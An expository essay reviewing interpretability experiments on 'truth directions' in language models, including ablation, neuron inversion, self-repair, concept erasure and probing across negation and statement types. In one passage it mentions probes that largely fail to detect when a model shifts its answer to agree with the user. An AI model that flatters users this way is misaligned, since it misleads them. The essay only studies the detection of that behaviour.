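*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a termination test for necessity and a recovery test for sufficiency. In a termination test, researchers remove the activity they have identified and measure how much performance drops, as in neuroscience lesion studies. In a recovery test, they remove the concept completely, then put back only the identified activity and measure how much performance returns.

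A recovery test evaluates a direction more fairly than a swap does. In a swap, the rest of the activation still pushes the model towards the original answer, so a direction that carries half of the signal may only produce a tie. After complete removal, the rest pushes the model towards neither answer. Complete removal is hard because it requires knowing everywhere the model stores the concept.

Zou and colleagues ran termination tests on utility (which of two situations is more desirable) in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, projecting out several kinds of direction and measuring the drop in accuracy. A direction from the words "Love" and "Hate" classified the situations well and steered the model's text, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The logistic regression direction classified best but barely changed the text. The difference-in-means direction did best overall.

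The "Love" and "Hate" result clearly shows that a direction can control a model's output without being necessary for its judgments. Utility is also close to sentiment, and Zou and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score the steered text.

For honesty, they added and subtracted directions instead. Adding one raised the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%. This is evidence that the direction can improve answers, but not that the unedited model relies on it.

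### Removing a truth direction from Qwen and Gemma models

Few experiments seem to remove a truth direction and then measure the model's true-or-false judgments. *From Directions to Cones* reports one on simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No", and almost always answered correctly before the edit. The researchers then set the activations' component along the direction to zero at every token and layer, and counted how many true statements changed from "Yes" to "No".

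They also looked for sets of two to five perpendicular directions and drew random mixtures from each set's "cone", meaning all mixtures of its directions with non-negative weights. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after removing a single direction. For sets with more than one direction, the percentage is an average over the mixtures, each removed on its own.

| Model | 1 direction | Set of 2 | Set of 3 | Set of 4 | Set of 5 |
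|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The first column includes only true statements, so its results are weaker evidence of necessity than they appear. Losing information about truth would not by itself make a model answer "No" every time. The model may default to "No" when the information is missing, or zero may lie far on the "false" side of the direction. Running the same edit on false statements would help, especially if the researchers compared the probability of "Yes" for true and false statements. Any remaining gap would mean that the model could still partly distinguish them.

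The search method makes the second explanation more plausible. It trains directions so that adding them to false statements produces "Yes", removing them from true statements produces "No", and responses to ordinary instructions stay the same. The second goal rewards a particular wrong answer instead of the loss of information. (The paper labels the single direction as difference in means but also describes training it, so it is unclear how far this applies to the first column.)

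General damage to the models is an unlikely cause, because removing the directions barely changed their predictions on 200 ordinary instructions (average KL divergence of 0.026 to 0.045). But this check wouldn't detect a bias towards "No", since the instructions don't ask for a verdict. As in the sentiment ablations, the edit may also delete part of the answer at the last token. The paper reports no comparison with random directions.

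Removing any one mixture changed every answer in Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to explain if the larger sets of directions are spare copies of the truth value. With five copies, removing one would leave four, and the model should still answer correctly. Either the model depends on all of these directions together, or removing any of them creates the same misleading "false" signal.

The paper also concludes that difference in means captures only one facet of truth, because only the first direction in each set overlaps with the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the other directions have cosine similarities of around 10⁻⁹ with it. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.017 in size, so these near-zero values probably come from how the researchers built the sets. The same search on film reviews found no meaningful set of directions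 for sentiment.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) removes the direction of the correct answer's own token in Minerva-7B, which is easy to confuse with removing a truth direction. Of 116 prompts that the model had answered truthfully, only 17 still produced the true answer, compared with 113 after removing a random direction. The model still wrote the right sentence except for the name. The paper treats this as a check that its method works, since removing the direction for a word should stop the model from producing that word. The result is not evidence about whether the model represents "true" in general.

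### Inverting the neurons behind a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on both true and false statements. They paired each known fact with a false version, made by replacing the answer with another of the same type. They then prompted the model to classify each statement as true or false, and kept only the pairs in which it classified both correctly.

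In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons as central to its true-or-false verdict. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream, so editing the neuron changes the stream along that direction but leaves what other components add along it unchanged. They replaced each neuron's value on a statement with its value on the paired statement, a dose of −1, and measured the logit gap between true and false statements.

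| Model | Neurons inverted | Gap before | Gap after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues say that the core carries more than half of the total effect, but this figure comes from inverting the core's signal. Inversion removes the core's contribution and adds its opposite, so it counts the contribution twice. If these neurons were the only route, inverting them would turn a gap of 7.78 into −7.78 and close 200% of it. If the score responds linearly, removing the core's signal would close half as much of the gap as inverting it, or about 26 to 28%.

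One or two neurons account for roughly a quarter of the gap, a large share in models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but most of the verdict depends on something else. The researchers tested 50 pairs in each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. After a full inversion, the average verdict was still correct for both true and false statements, and it changed only when they pushed the neurons further.

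This is better evidence about necessity than the changed "Yes" answers, because it covers both classes and uses values from real statements. But it doesn't test a direction fitted to truth in the residual stream. Such a direction could combine the contributions of many neurons and matter much more.

### Self-repair

When removing a component has little effect, later parts of the model may have made up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues found this in Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. The model's late MLPs normally push down the most likely next token, but they do so less when an earlier layer contributes less to that token, which offsets some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda later studied such self-repair more systematically and, according to Ahmad and colleagues, concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

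Part of this effect comes from rescaling. The model divides the final activation by a measure of its size before converting it into logits. If removing one component changes an activation from (3, 4) to (0, 4), its length falls from 5 to 4, so the remaining component is 25% larger after the division, even if no later part of the model responds to the removal.

In the truth experiment, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They attribute the rest to "counterweights", later components that already oppose the core in the unedited model. For a later component, they measure E, its contribution to the correct verdict, and fit

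E = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose applied to the core, and "own" is the contribution when λ is 0. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its opposition weakens as the core's signal does.

They tested 81 later directions, chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those 68 directions were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects at doses in between fairly well. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron lowered the gap by 5.7 in the unedited model but raised it by 8.7 once the core was far past inversion.

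A counterweight makes a component's effect on the output smaller than what the component writes. If the core adds 5 to the score and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response, removing the core lowers the score by 3, which is how much the output really depends on it. A backup that became active only when the core was missing could hide the core's importance, because the score might hardly fall even though the core had produced the answer in the normal run. Ahmad and colleagues didn't need such backups to explain their data but acknowledge that they can't rule them out.

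The compensation was also limited. The main counterweights restored between 6 and 11% of what the edits to the core had destroyed in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and 11 to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. Later components could therefore explain why removing a truth direction had a somewhat smaller effect than expected, but in these models they could hardly explain why a removal had no effect at all.

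### Removing everything a linear probe can read

The other common reason for a small effect is that the same information also lies along other directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, proposes checking for this by training a new probe after the removal. He tested small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After he removed a probe's direction, a new probe was almost always as accurate as the old one. In one transformer, the removal reduced the model's task accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was 100% accurate.

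Suppose a model stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the label perfectly from the second. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first number, but doesn't change if they use only the second.

Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a small drop in performance after removing a direction establishes necessity. This is right about the label information, but a large drop can show that the model needs the direction. If the model fails while another copy of the label survives, that copy evidently doesn't help it. Because that copy remains, the experiment can't show what would happen if the model lost access to the label altogether.

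Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to remove the information itself. Researchers use iterative nullspace projection to collect probe directions until no linear probe does better than chance. They then remove all these directions while the model runs and measure its behaviour.

When Jiang used this procedure, several results reversed. One model had lost only 0.02% of its accuracy on a task that involves counting ones in a string of bits when a single direction was removed, but it lost almost all of it when the whole set was removed. In two pretrained models, removing the whole set reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

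Iterative projection also removes other information, so a large loss shows only that the model depends on something in the removed space, which may not be the property itself. The random sets matched the number of directions but not the size of the change to the activations.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids most of this extra damage. A fitted linear classifier can tell two classes apart only if their average activations differ, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. In the two-number example, the averages for y = 1 and y = −1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Unlike removing one probe's direction, making these averages equal removes both copies at once, along a single direction.

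Even a perfect linear erasure leaves other ways to recover the concept. Suppose true statements have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and false ones have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. An MLP could use this product. If the edit covers only one layer, later layers might also recompute the truth value from the original words.

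Ying and colleagues used both kinds of erasure to remove truth information from recorded activations of Llama-3.3-70B. When they erased one type of truth with LEACE, newly trained probes for that type performed at chance, while probes for other types still worked perfectly on their own data. They did not run the model with these erasures in place, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model relies on the erased information to produce its answers.

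### How many truth directions are there?

Most of the evidence on whether truth lies along only one direction comes from probes, so it is only correlational. Li and colleagues found a second accurate probe at right angles to the first, which suggested that truth might need more than one direction. But both probes could be detecting the same label. If a label y is stored in two coordinates, as (y, y), a probe on either coordinate recovers it, and the two probes are at right angles.

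Negation gives a better reason to expect a second direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions. According to the summary in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), one direction represents truth for both affirmative and negated statements, and the other depends on polarity, meaning whether a statement is negated.

The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. The first number below depends only on truth, while the second also depends on polarity.

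| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The difference-in-means direction for affirmative statements points along (1, 2). The dot product with (1, 2) is 1 − 4 = −3 for true negated statements and 3 for false ones, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. This would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on statements with an inserted negation. If the training data includes both kinds of statement, the second coordinate cancels and the direction becomes (1, 0), which classifies all four groups correctly.

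Removing (1, 0) would prevent a linear probe trained on all four groups from reading truth, but the second number would remain. A model that represents whether a statement contains "not" could combine that information with the second number to recover the truth value. A small drop after removing a general truth direction could therefore mean that the model uses the polarity-dependent one, even if no linear probe could recover truth from the mixed data after the removal.

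Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that truth probes generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the model, not the probing method.

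They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Success also doesn't mean that only one direction exists. If the second number in the table were 0.5 instead of 2, a probe for affirmative statements would classify the negated ones correctly (1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for true ones), but truth would still occupy two dimensions.

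Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on question answering and on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder in three topics. Probes trained on a copy of the model with random weights scored 0.50 to 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the directions come from what the model has learned. The study didn't edit the activations, so the same direction could be readable in all these settings without affecting the model's answers in any of them.

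Ying and colleagues make the most detailed case that truth lies along several directions. They compared statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others. But these probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, and no better when the prompt asked for false statements. A probe trained on all the data still worked in every case, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

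They then removed such general directions one at a time and retrained the probe after each removal. The first five directions, all at right angles to each other, were accurate across the different types. Five probably overstates how many separate truth features the model has, because a probe can find two copies of one label. The directions left for individual types are more informative. They stayed accurate on their own type but fell close to chance on the others, whereas copies of one general truth value would have worked on every type.

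The relevant direction may also depend on the layer and the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and later ones for reasoning, and that an instruction to judge correctness changes how well probes transfer. This too is probing evidence, but it suggests that removing a direction fitted to bare statements could leave a model's answers unchanged when it is following an instruction, because it may then use a different direction.
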